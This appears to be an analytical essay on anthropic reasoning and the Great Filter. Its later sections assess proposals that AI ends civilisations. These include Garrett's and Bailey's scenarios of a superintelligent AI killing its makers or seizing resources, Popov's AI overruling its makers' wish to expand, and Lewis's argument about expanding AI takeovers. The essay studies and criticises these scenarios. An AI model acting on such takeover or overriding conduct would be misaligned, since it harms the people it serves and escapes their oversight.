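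If the reference class includes our possible descendants, SSA's verdict depends on the fraction of all observers who are at the human stage. Suppose a civilisation that expands eventually has a trillion times as many members as it had before, and that the universe is large enough for some civilisations to expand under either hypothesis. Then about one observer in a trillion is at the human stage if every civilisation at that stage goes on to expand, and about one in a million if only one civilisation in a million does. SSA now favours the late filter by a million to one, just as SIA did.

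The two rules give this result for different reasons. SIA favours worlds with many civilisations like ours, and with that many, the sky would be silent only if p is small. SSA with descendants in the reference class favours a small p directly, however many human-stage civilisations there are. It would therefore also support a universe in which we are alone and will soon die out, which SIA would count against because such a universe has so few observers. Extending the reference class back to simpler creatures would favour easier steps between them and us, since hard steps would make observers at our stage a smaller fraction of the class.

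Grace also applied a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, which the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006. It weights a hypothesis by the chance that at least one observer has exactly your memories. Any given observer is very unlikely to have them, so this chance grows almost in proportion to the number of observers, and the results are usually close to those of SIA.

Her thesis finds that SIA and full non-indexical conditioning reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives different results with some parameters. It concludes that we should expect extinction more than we otherwise would if we are confident that one of the three rules is correct. This is a bit too strong, because SSA with only human-stage observers gives no shift. There are also other rules.

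*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* proposes one of these, called full indexical conditioning. It multiplies the chance that someone with your memories exists by the chance of drawing that person from all M observers. If ε is the tiny chance that any given observer has your memories, the result is

εM × 1/M = ε

M cancels out as long as there is at least one observer, so our existence counts only against hypotheses that make it unlikely that anyone exists. If we count only human-stage civilisations in our past light cone, and n is their expected number, the chance that at least one arises is 63% when n is 1 and almost 100% when n is a million. Our existence therefore favours the larger n by only 1.6 to 1, and in a much larger universe it would favour neither value by much.

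*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* also argues that the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class is large enough for the question. But a question about how many civilisations expand seems to need a class that includes their descendants, which brings back the doomsday shift. The paper accepts that shift for the total number of humans, but considers it mild compared with what we might learn from other evidence.

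### Whether civilisations were also common earlier

Soon after Grace published her argument, Stuart Armstrong replied that it ignored time. A civilisation that evolved in 2,000 years and appeared 2,000 years after its galaxy formed would probably be the first, so an empty sky would give it no reason to suspect a filter. If a civilisation that evolved just as quickly appeared when its galaxy was a trillion years old, an empty sky would be overwhelming evidence of a filter.

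We know roughly how old our galaxy is, so neither civilisation could be ours. Armstrong concluded that SIA should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about our time. SIA then shows at most that many such civilisations exist now. To infer a late filter, we must also assume that civilisations were common early enough to have reached us. If they all appeared at about the same time as us, the sky would be empty even if every one of them went on to expand. SIA would favour that history too, because it contains many observers in our position.

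Armstrong also showed that the result depends on which worlds we consider. In one of his examples, we start with a 10% credence in an early filter and think early-filter worlds with many civilisations are twice as likely as those with few. Applying SIA raises our credence in an early filter to about 12%. He expected that a fuller analysis would still find a higher risk of doom, but only slightly higher.

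Grace answered that her simple model assumed the same proportions of civilisations in early-filter and late-filter worlds at all times. A filter that used to lie at a certain stage probably still does. She also argued that, for a world of any given size, SIA makes a late filter more likely. We can hide this effect by assuming that early-filter worlds are larger, but we could hide ordinary evidence in the same way. For example, drawing ball number 17 would normally favour an urn with only odd-numbered balls over one with both odd and even numbers, but not if we had assumed that someone draws twice as many balls from the mixed urn.

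Armstrong is right that the argument depends on an assumption about history, but a late filter does not require a strange assumption. Suppose civilisations in the Galaxy either arise steadily over 10 billion years or all appear in a single wave lasting 1,000 years. If the total number is the same, a wave that happens now puts 10 million times as many civilisations at our time as the steady history does. But if the wave could have come at any time, the chance of it coming now was only one in 10 million. These effects cancel, so SIA does not favour waves over steady histories. If civilisations are common, the choice between a wave that happens to include us and a steady history in which almost no one expands then depends on which seemed less unlikely beforehand.

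Nobody has proposed a mechanism that would synchronise civilisations to within 1,000 years. Annis's gamma-ray bursts would synchronise them only to within many millions of years, which isn't close enough if expansion is fast. The size of the shift depends on how uncertain we are about n. Armstrong's examples produced small shifts because the number of civilisations differed only by a factor of two. The shift is very large if that number could differ by many orders of magnitude.

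### Slow expansion and human survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply SIA to a model that includes time and the speed of expansion, v. They count civilisations that reach our stage when the universe is 13.8 billion years old, in places that no expanding civilisation has occupied. Before we look at the sky, the weight of a hypothesis is

n × e^(−np(v/c)³)

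The second factor is the chance that nobody has overrun us. They give equal credence to every order of magnitude of the rate at which human-stage civilisations arise. Adding up the weights over that range gives a total proportional to

1/(p(v/c)³)

SIA therefore lowers our estimates of both p and v, because rarer or slower expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours.

Suppose you think the fastest practical speed of expansion is equally likely to be 0.1c or 0.9c. The speeds differ by a factor of 9, so SIA favours the lower one by 9³, or 729 to 1. Olson and Ord round this to about 1,000 to 1, or 99.9% confidence. The result requires a wide range of possible values for n. If p could be as low as one in 10,000 and v as low as 0.1c, n must have some chance of being well below one and some chance of being well above 10 million.

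Searching the sky can reverse the effect on speed, because an empty sky counts most against slow civilisations. The chance that a place is both unoccupied and has an empty sky is the same at any speed:

e^(−np(v/c)³) × e^(−np(1 − (v/c)³)) = e^(−np)

If we were sure to notice every expanding civilisation in our past light cone, finding none would therefore return our beliefs about speed to where they were before we applied SIA. A less complete search that finds none only partly reverses the shift. The table starts with equal credence in the two speeds and applies a formula that Olson and Ord derive for a search that finds nothing.

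| Share of expanding civilisations we would have noticed | SIA preference for 0.1c over 0.9c | Credence in 0.1c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 67 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10% | 7.5 to 1 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 50% |

They leave open how much we would already have noticed. Even a search that would find only 1% of expanding civilisations removes most of the original 729 to 1 preference.

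A search that finds nothing cannot reverse the shift towards a small p, however complete the search is, because we can explain an empty sky by lowering our estimate of n, which leaves the 1/p weighting in place. Olson and Ord find that the weighting would disappear only if humanity began to expand across space. That would multiply the weight of each hypothesis by p and cancel the 1/p exactly, but it would come too late to help us prepare.

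They also argue that the shift must raise our estimate of the risk of extinction, even though civilisations can fail to expand for harmless reasons. Suppose p is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that a survivor expands. If our beliefs about these two chances are independent, then under SIA we divide our credence in each value of either chance by that value, which makes us more pessimistic about both.

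How much more pessimistic SIA makes us depends on what we believed at the start. If we thought the chance of survival was equally likely to be 90% or 50%, SIA would raise our credence in 50% only to 64%. If we thought it could be anywhere from one in a million to one, with every order of magnitude equally likely, SIA would make us almost certain that it was near the bottom of that range. So p could shift enormously without an enormous change in the risk of extinction, because most of the shift could come from whether survivors expand.

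Olson and Ord suggest a partial test. If SIA is right, Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send a small spacecraft to another star at 0.2c, should run into serious unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds prove practical, they say, we should also distrust the prediction of increased extinction risk, which comes from the same reasoning. But this tests that prediction only weakly, because a thorough search of the sky would remove the preference for low speeds but not the prediction about p.

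Kipping reaches a seemingly different result by assuming that observers and expanding civilisations become more common together, which amounts to keeping p fixed. Observers are then scarce if there are too few civilisations, but also if there are too many, because expansion leaves nowhere for new observers to arise. The SIA weight is greatest when expanding civilisations have filled about 63% of the universe. He argues that SIA therefore gives some support to the existence of expansion that blocks new observers, since a crowded universe without it would seem to conflict with the silence. But SIA would give even more weight to a universe full of civilisations that never expand, and these could easily be too quiet for us to have found.

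### Simulated observers

The count so far includes only civilisations that evolved on planets. Xu, whose essay is based on interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that SIA gives far more weight to observers in computer simulations. An intergalactic civilisation might use some of its resources to simulate earlier stages of history, including people whose experiences match ours. If so, simulated people could greatly outnumber everyone who ever lived at the human stage.

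This builds on Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in one. SIA strongly favours the third possibility, because it contains the most observers who could be us.

Suppose an expanding civilisation would simulate a trillion times as many people in our apparent situation, per galaxy, as would live on planets if the filter were late. SIA then favours expansion with simulations over a late filter by a trillion to one. Even if we initially thought there was only a one-in-a-million chance that such simulations are possible and contain conscious people, the odds after applying SIA would still favour expansion with simulations by about a million to one.

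The number of simulations is greatest when expanding civilisations can use nearly all the available resources. This requires roughly one expanding civilisation in each region that such a civilisation could reach. Given that, the number hardly depends on whether many human-stage civilisations arose and few expanded, or few arose and most expanded. Xu concludes that, under SIA, we are probably in a simulation but have no strong reason to expect that unsimulated civilisations face a late filter.

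If we assume that we are not in a simulation, simulated observers drop out of the count and SIA again favours a late filter, with many civilisations reaching the human stage but having little chance of expanding. This case may matter more for our decisions, since an unsimulated civilisation could affect far more of the future than a simulated one. If we are in a simulation, our own prospects may not be any better, because simulating our expansion across space would take much more computation than simulating the present. The objection is still serious for anyone who wants to use SIA to predict humanity's future, because SIA leads first to the much stranger conclusion that we are in a simulation.

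### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed the theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, so the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

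If they ran the experiment anyway and it favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the larger one by a million to one. Most people find this absurd, but the argument for a late filter uses the same reasoning. It draws a very confident conclusion about biology and the future of technology from the number of observers, without any study of either.

SSA has a similar problem. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, considers someone who gives a one-in-a-billion chance to solipsism, the belief that nobody else is conscious. Under SSA, this person's chance of being who they are is one in 100 billion if about 100 billion other people have been conscious, and 100% if nobody else has. SSA therefore favours solipsism by 100 billion to one, which raises the person's credence in it to 99%. A narrower reference class avoids this only if it leaves out nearly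 everyone else.

A defender of SSA can reply that any method will mislead people whose evidence is unusual. In an example from *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, someone who starts with no idea how large any country is, and learns only that they were born in Monaco, should be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. They would be wrong, but few people are born in Monaco. This defence is reasonable for modest conclusions based on little evidence. It is less convincing when the odds shift by billions to one and we have plenty of other evidence, as we do about whether other people are conscious.

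Lacki proposes separating facts about the world from facts about which observer you are. Suppose an experimenter wakes you either on Monday only, or on Monday and again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. You don't know which plan the experimenter chose. You then learn that it is Monday. SSA favours the shorter plan by two to one, because all of its awakenings happen on Monday but only half of the longer plan's do. Lacki says that learning the day should not change how likely you think each plan is, because someone was certain to wake on Monday under either plan.

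He contrasts this with a longer plan in which the experimenter wakes you on only one of the two days, without telling you which. Under that plan you had a 50% chance of waking on Monday, so learning that it is Monday is evidence for the shorter plan. The doomsday argument resembles the original case. Someone would be born 100-billionth whether or not trillions of people followed, so our place in the order of births is no evidence of how many will follow.

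In Lacki's method, we list the physically different ways each theory could turn out and compare how likely each makes the facts. Knowing which observer you are can change how much weight you give to different ways of assessing the theories, but it doesn't directly favour any theory. This blocks the inference from SSA to a small human future. The number of civilisations may still matter, because the chance that a particular planet produces one is a physical fact that theories can disagree about.

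*Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects both SSA and SIA for questions like these. It argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign credences purely about which observer you are, so we should not use such credences to draw conclusions about the physical world. On this view, the philosopher's mistake was using them to answer a question about physics, and using SSA instead of SIA would not have helped. The paper leaves open whether some of these arguments could be restated without such credences.

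### Choosing actions instead of probabilities

If we reject both rules, we still have to make decisions. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes looking for the best action without first working out the probability that we are a particular observer. He notes that someone who uses SIA and someone who uses SSA can calculate different probabilities and still always make the same choice.

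In the coin toss, before anyone sees a room number, the machine offers everyone a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They all reason alike, so either everyone buys or nobody does. If they care about the group's total winnings, they should pay up to 99p each, as if they were 99% confident of tails, because tails would give 1,000 people a winning ticket, while heads would give only ten people a losing one. If they care about average winnings per person, they should pay only up to 50p. Both prices assume a fair coin, and they differ only because of what the people value.

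Armstrong applies this approach to the presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument, and says it removes their counterintuitive aspects. The philosopher no longer has to claim that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely. Someone who cares about total welfare might still act as if it were, because a choice shared by more people has larger effects.

The same applies to the filter. If a million civilisations face the same decision as we do, a good choice helps all of them, so someone who cares about total welfare should give that possibility a million times more weight than the possibility that we are alone. According to a comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, SIA and anthropic decision theory combined with a concern for total welfare both point to roughly the largest number of civilisations that does not make the silence too unlikely. Someone who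 cares about average welfare would not give a world extra weight for containing more civilisations.

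## The claim that AI silences civilisations before they can be seen

We can't infer what a late filter would be from the silence or from our own existence. Several writers have proposed AI. In some of their accounts, AI destroys the civilisation that builds it. In others, AI survives but prefers not to spread, or spreads too quietly for us to notice.

### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

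In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets, so a single disaster can end them. The article appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Astronautica*.

He describes two kinds of disaster. While AI still depends on its makers, rival groups may build it into their weapons and let it make military decisions so fast that a conflict escalates into nuclear war, which would destroy both the civilisation and its machines. Later, a superintelligent AI might see its makers as a waste of energy and space and kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

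Settling several planets would reduce the danger, because if disaster struck one, the others could survive and learn from it. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while self-sustaining settlements may take many decades or centuries, because settlers face hard limits on energy and materials and AI needs only better software and more computing power to improve. He expects AI to come first in every civilisation, and so puts L at about 100 to 200 years. We have been sending out radio waves for about a century, so on this estimate our civilisation would end within the next hundred years or so.

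He then puts L into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and he optimistically sets the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology at 0.1. This makes N equal to 0.01 × L, so only one or two civilisations are transmitting in the Galaxy at any time.

The same figures imply that one new civilisation appears per century, or 100 million over the Galaxy's 10-billion-year history. If each had more than about a 3 in 100 million chance of expanding, the chance that none had expanded would be less than 5%. Garrett's filter therefore has to stop all but about one civilisation in 30 million.

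### Whether AI comes first everywhere

We know of only one civilisation, and it has neither built a superintelligence nor settled another planet. Garrett still has a decent reason to generalise, because the difficulties of space travel come largely from physics, which is the same everywhere. But a species with weaker gravity or a habitable planet nearby might settle a second world much sooner than we can. Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settlement, so faster progress in AI could bring both superintelligence and settlement sooner.

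For the claim to hold, an AI catastrophe must strike almost every civilisation before it settles other planets. Suppose that once a civilisation adopts AI, a catastrophe is equally likely in any year and takes 100 years to arrive on average, while settlement takes 300 years. About 5% of civilisations (e^(−3)), or 5 million of the 100 million, would settle other planets first. If only one in a thousand of these went on to spread between the stars, that would still leave 5,000 expanding civilisations. To bring that number down to three, settlement would have to take more than 1,000 years.

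It is also unclear how much protection settlement would give. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article about Garrett's paper, argues that superintelligent machines could reach a space colony before human settlers did. If so, colonies would protect a civilisation from nuclear war at home but not from a hostile AI.

### Whether almost no civilisation escapes

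Garrett thinks all civilisations will probably misjudge the effects of AI, because it develops so much faster than anything before it. Centauri Dreams expresses doubt about this, since our sense of what is probable comes from our own situation. The war scenario, for example, requires rival groups with weapons that can kill everyone, and a species with a single government might avoid it.

Even a few long-lived exceptions would change Garrett's estimate of N. If 1% of civilisations survived and kept transmitting for 10 million years, the average L would be about 100,000 years, and about 1,000 civilisations would be transmitting now.

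Garrett's advice makes this problem worse. He calls for strict global regulation of AI but admits that it may be impossible to achieve. If regulation had saved one in a million of 100 million civilisations in our Galaxy, about 100 would have survived, and any of them might have expanded. If it has never saved any of them, we have little reason to expect it to save us. Earlier civilisations would also have seen a silent sky, so Garrett could not reply that we have a warning they lacked.

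### What happens to the machines

If an AI killed its makers but carried on, the civilisation would not fall silent. Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* suggests that human intelligence may be only a brief phase before machines take over. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy.

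A nuclear war might also destroy the machines if they still depended on human industry, but Garrett gives no comparable reason for a superintelligent AI to disappear after killing its makers. He takes the lack of galaxy-wide civilisations as further evidence of a filter, although an AI that took over could build such a civilisation itself. Centauri Dreams points out that we should then be able to see it.

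Ellery adds that a filter can't explain the Fermi paradox if it strikes after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes, presumably because the probes would keep spreading without their makers. Such probes need AI to work, so the catastrophe must come after AI becomes dangerous but before it can run a probe. A war could happen in that gap, but it is harder to imagine an AI that can defeat an entire civilisation yet can't operate a mine and a factory on an asteroid.

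### Why the null results do not confirm it

Garrett is right that a short L is consistent with the failure of searches so far, but many other explanations are too. The table uses the formula for the chance of silence and again assumes that we would notice one in a thousand of the detectable signals crossing the Earth.

| Explanation | New civilisations per year | Years detectable | Chance of silence |
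|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends civilisations early | 0.01 | 150 | 99.85% |
| Civilisations last much longer | 0.01 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Civilisations are rare but very long-lived | 0.00000001 | 10 million | 99.99% |

The last row uses a combined chance of life, intelligence and technology a million times smaller than Garrett's. He mentions that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude below his. With those values, no catastrophe is needed to explain the silence. Even with his own values, the silence is only 1.1 times as likely with a lifetime of 150 years as with one of 10,000.

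Garrett points out that large radio telescopes cover only a small part of the sky at a time and would probably miss a handful of transmitters scattered across the Galaxy. Their failure to find any is therefore even weaker evidence about how long civilisations last.

A single detection would be far more informative. Only about one in 10,000 of the Galaxy's stars lies within 1,000 light years of us. If only one or two civilisations were transmitting in the Galaxy, we would be very unlikely to find one that close, so doing so would suggest that civilisations last much longer or arise much more often than Garrett supposes.

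### Whether civilisations die or only become undetectable

*Blink and you'll miss it* explains the same silence by a shrinking detection window, without destroying anyone.

Earth provides some evidence for this explanation. Garrett notes that our technology has already moved partly away from the signals that most searches look for. We made that change without collapsing, whereas we know of no civilisation that AI has destroyed.

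More radio silence can't help us choose between the two explanations. We would need to find a civilisation, or its remains, after its radio signals had stopped. If it was still using a lot of energy, an infrared telescope might detect its waste heat. Pollution could also help. A planet with long-lasting carbon tetrafluoride in its air but no unusual amount of short-lived nitrogen dioxide would once have had industry, but its inhabitants might have died or switched to cleaner energy. We would need some sign of recent activity to tell which.

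### Bailey's argument by elimination

In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) arrives at AI as his candidate for the filter by ruling out the alternatives. He wrote the essay for intelligence professionals, and it does not appear to have been peer reviewed.

He argues that we should treat the Earth as a typical planet of its kind, and so rejects the idea that life is rare. But an observer's own planet can't be a random sample in this respect.

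Bailey then argues that natural disasters are an unlikely filter because the record of past disasters understates the danger, since the worst ones leave nobody to study it. Suppose half of all planets suffer a giant impact, and observers appear on only 10% of those planets but on all of the others. By a formula that Bailey takes from Ćirković, only 9% of observers would find that their own planet had suffered an impact. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if our record understates the danger, disasters could have stopped more civilisations elsewhere than we would guess.

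He also cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and others that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. The estimate is better evidence that natural disasters are not our main danger, but we can't infer from it how often life or intelligence arises.

Of the dangers civilisations create for themselves, Bailey thinks climate change is slow enough for people to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and we have survived them so far. But AI is spreading quickly, and even its developers can't fully explain its behaviour. He compares it to a second intelligent species and notes that the Neanderthals fared badly when they met modern humans. An intelligent machine could have almost any goal, but more resources and power would help it achieve nearly all of them, so it would probably compete with its makers.

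This is a reason to worry about AI, but an AI that seeks more resources also has a reason to expand. Bailey says finding an artificial intelligence with no trace of biological predecessors would support AI as the filter. Such a discovery would support the claim that AI replaces its makers, but it would also show that a civilisation can still be detected after that happens. His argument explains the silence only if the AI remains hidden or dies out in nearly every case.

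His other suggestion needs only one civilisation to go wrong. A competitive AI might be moving through space and destroying any biological species that reveals itself. But if the AI is D light years from a new civilisation, the civilisation's signals take D years to reach it, and it needs at least another D years to get there. To limit each civilisation to 200 years of transmission, the AI would need a base within 100 light years of every one. Covering the Galaxy would take at least 250,000 bases, and we would have to have missed them all. Finding a civilisation that had broadcast unharmed for many thousands of years would be strong evidence against this idea.

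### Popov's cautious AI

In May 2026 Sergey Popov suggested in *Troitsky Variant*, a Russian science newspaper, that AI might keep civilisations at home without harming them. The article is not peer-reviewed research. Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, summarises it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for their members to manage, and so to hand more major decisions to AI. If people want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI may see no point in it.

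The AI would have to gain this influence before any self-sufficient colony left, because colonies outside its control could keep spreading. AIs in nearly every civilisation would also have to reach the same decision and keep to it for millions of years. Finding even one expanding civilisation would count heavily against Popov's proposal. The proposal also doesn't explain the lack of signals, since a civilisation that stays at home can still use radio.

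Prestige may not be the main motive either. Ivliev describes SpaceX's plans to launch up to a million satellites that would run AI in orbit, and later to make parts for such satellites on the Moon. These commercial plans may fail, but they suggest that demand for computing power could itself be a reason to expand.

### Ivliev's quiet probes

Ivliev agrees that a rational AI might not want a galactic empire, but thinks it would still want backups. His paper is a preprint, according to Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. The paper centres on a threshold he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", at which AI can run, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little help. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it.

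After that, each probe would take little energy to launch. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year would need 10,000 years to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

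Ivliev says that backups are worthwhile if

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation living in only one place, not the chance of expansion. V is the value the civilisation places on its long-term survival, and c is the share of its energy budget that the backups use. A civilisation that uses 10^16 watts would need about one part in 7 billion of its energy to launch one probe a year. If it valued survival as much as its entire energy budget, even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster would justify the launches.

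The formula leaves out the danger that the probes create. Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous and expects civilisations to limit it, but a safeguard could fail over millions of years. If d is the chance that the probes lead to the destruction of their makers, the condition becomes

pV > c + dV

When V is large, c hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether p is greater than d. A cautious AI might reasonably conclude that it isn't, however few resources the probes require.

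But Ivliev's case against universal non-expansion doesn't require every AI to want backups. Civilisations may have different values, and a single old civilisation that cared about preserving life or knowledge could seed a large region. This is Hart's point about exceptions, applied to machines. Ivliev also considers civilisations devoted to computing at home. They would still benefit from copies elsewhere unless they faced no risk of local disaster or did not care about their long-term survival.

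He concludes that no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever passed the threshold. He therefore explains the lack of probes here by a filter that comes before AI can run industry in space. If few civilisations ever arose, they need not have behaved alike, but if there were 100 million in the Galaxy, nearly all must have failed to reach the threshold, as in Garrett's account. His claim that expansion would be quiet also requires every group of probes to keep its energy use low.

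Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive objects. Finding an old alien probe would count against his claim that nobody nearby passed the threshold, but would support his claim that expansion is quiet. Careful searches that found nothing would support the filter and leave quiet expansion untested. A galaxy glowing with industrial waste heat would be the clearest evidence against quiet expansion.

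### Dougan on conscious machines

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children. The manuscript still has placeholders for its submission and acceptance dates and shows no sign of peer review.

He projects that the global birth rate will fall to about 1.35 children per woman. The population would then drop from a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084 to 10 million by about 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. He expects the same decline in any species that develops contraception, reduces infant mortality and becomes comfortable enough to have priorities other than having children.

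This decline would have to happen to every group in almost every civilisation. If a single group of a million people grew by 1% a year while everyone else declined, it would number about 145 million after 500 years. Dougan replies that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling birth rate, so a lasting recovery in one would count against his argument. The decline is also slow, since he still expects about 2 billion people in 2200, near the end of the period in which Ivliev guesses humanity will reach the threshold for AI-run industry in space.

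Machines might outlast their makers, so Dougan asks why we don't see them colonising the Galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious and so remain tools, which stop working when nobody needs them. He takes the silence as evidence for this, because he thinks we would see conscious machines spreading if any existed.

The inference works only if other civilisations have existed and built advanced machines. Suppose we have 50% credence that machines become conscious, and 50% that civilisations are so rare that none came before us in our part of the universe. Even if conscious machines always spread visibly and unconscious ones never do, the silence lowers our credence in conscious machines only from 50% to 33%. If we start with 90% credence that civilisations are that rare, our credence in conscious machines falls only to 47%.

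The link between consciousness and expansion is doubtful too. A probe has to navigate, repair itself and build copies, but it may not need to be conscious to do so, and a conscious machine might choose to stay at home. We can therefore infer something from the silence about what machines have done, but very little about whether they are conscious. Dougan's inference would fail if machines that we had good reason to think unconscious ran a self-sustaining industry in space, even if the sky stayed silent.

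## Whether silence should change an estimate of AI catastrophe

An empty sky can seem to support opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is. If AI usually destroys the civilisation that builds it, that might explain why we see no other civilisations. But if the AI then usually spreads through space, we should see those AIs, and their absence might suggest that people exaggerate the danger.

Gregory Lewis's short essay *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012, reposted 2015) begins with a parenthetical remark from a blog post by Robin Hanson. Hanson thought that some disaster might stop civilisations from making visible use of the resources around them, but added that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An unfriendly AI here is one that far surpasses humans and pursues goals that are bad for them.

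The lasting expansion at the end of Hanson's filter need not be biological, so an AI that displaces its makers and then spreads through space has passed the filter. Lewis points out that we neither see such an AI nor have been wiped out by one, so AIs of this kind can't be what stops most civilisations like ours.

He adds an argument he calls stronger. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage and almost none has produced an expanding AI, so the main danger must be something else. Conversely, if expanding AI is the main danger, few civilisations can have reached our stage, so the filter must lie behind us. Greater confidence that the filter lies ahead should therefore make us doubt that expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa.

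The reasoning correctly rules out expanding takeovers as the explanation for the silence, as long as we would see them. But since civilisations may be very rare, an expanding takeover could still be likely here. In an example Lewis himself gives, one planet in 10^100 produces intelligent life, and one civilisation in ten gets safely through the development of superintelligent AI. The sky would then be silent, and humanity would have a 90% chance of disaster.

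A more recent blog post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, draws a conclusion that does not follow, given this counterexample. The post assumes that humanity is typical and that present trends will continue. AIs elsewhere should then have taken over and used ever more energy, and we should see stars suddenly brighten, dim or vanish. Since we don't, the post infers that something will limit growth before our energy use rises by another five to seven orders of magnitude. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about the usual AI takeover scenario.

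A commenter replies that the post treats the absence of AIs as evidence but ignores the absence of surviving civilisations, which would also have spread. The same method could support the opposite conclusion: some civilisations must have wanted to expand and none reached us, so something destroys civilisations, and AI is a leading candidate. The commenter rejects both arguments and concludes that we were wrong to assume that other star systems are like ours.

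### An early filter or hard AI

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*, a short post from 2014, states the choice more carefully. Once a civilisation has built advanced AI, the AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before that point. Either AI is hard to build, or we may be about to build it and the filter must be behind us.

The difficulty of developing AI could explain the silence only if AI is practically impossible, or so hard that nearly every civilisation dies or gives up first. If every civilisation took 10,000 years to develop it, the delay would be trivial compared with the billions of years available. Civilisations must also be unable to expand without AI. Ellery's point that self-replicating probes need AI makes this more plausible, but the probes may need only enough intelligence to navigate, mine and build.

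Commenters on the post suggest other explanations for the silence. One says that if a Great Filter exists, something surprising must be true somewhere, so we should take seriously even unlikely ideas, such as a mistake in our astrophysics. Another suggests that travel between stars may simply be too hard, and claims that all but one of the spacecraft to leave the solar system had failed within decades. A reply corrects this, noting that three of the five probes sent to the outer solar system were still working, including two launched in 1977. Machines can therefore last for decades in space, but a slow interstellar voyage would take thousands of years.

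A third commenter proposes that AI is fairly easy to build but that civilisations tend to die just before they build it. But civilisations would develop technologies in different orders, so an unrelated danger would not consistently occur just before AI. The danger would have to come from something closely tied to AI, such as AI-powered weapons, a possibility similar to Garrett's war scenario.

We can't infer from any of these possibilities how likely a takeover is once a civilisation has built advanced AI. If the filter is early, AI might be perfectly safe or almost certainly fatal.

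### Which outcomes we could see

It helps to sort the possible futures of a human-stage civilisation by whether anyone could see them from far away:

| Outcome | What happens | Visible from afar |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding takeover | AI displaces its makers and spreads through space | Yes |
| Expansion under the makers' aims | The makers spread, or machines spread on their behalf | Yes |
| Quiet end | The civilisation dies or collapses for good, with no expanding successor | No |
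| Quiet survival | The civilisation lives on without spreading visibly | No |

AI could contribute to all four. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to grab resources beyond Earth among the possible consequences. The weapons could cause a quiet end, and the races could begin an expansion under human control. An autocracy might lead to either expansion or quiet survival, depending on whether it sought colonies.

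Let t be the chance that a human-stage civilisation ends in an expanding takeover, and m the chance that it expands under its makers' aims. Then p, the chance that it becomes an expanding civilisation, is t + m, and the chance of silence is

e^(−n(t + m))

Silence therefore limits n(t + m), to about 3.4 if expansion happens at half the speed of light. But t and m appear only as a sum, so a world in which t is 0.8 and m is 0.1 is just as likely to be silent as one in which t is 0.1 and m is 0.8. If we thought beforehand that an expanding takeover was twice as likely as expansion under the makers' aims, we should still think so after looking at the sky.

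This assumes that both kinds of expansion are equally fast and visible. If surviving makers usually left the stars alone while hostile AIs rebuilt them, silence would count more heavily against takeover. It also assumes that any rise in t is matched by an equal fall in m, which may be wrong. Suppose an AI always expands after a takeover, but only half of the civilisations that avoid a takeover expand. Then p is 0.95 if 90% of civilisations suffer a takeover, and 0.55 if 10% do.

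Silence then favours the lower risk of takeover, but the size of the effect depends on n. If we knew that n was 10, silence would favour the lower risk by 55 to 1. But the chance of silence would be only 0.4%, so silence would be a good reason to doubt that n was 10. If n is equally likely to be in any order of magnitude from 10^(−10) to 10^10, the ratio shrinks to 1.02 to 1, because a small n makes silence almost equally likely whether the risk is high or low.

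### How much each outcome gains or loses

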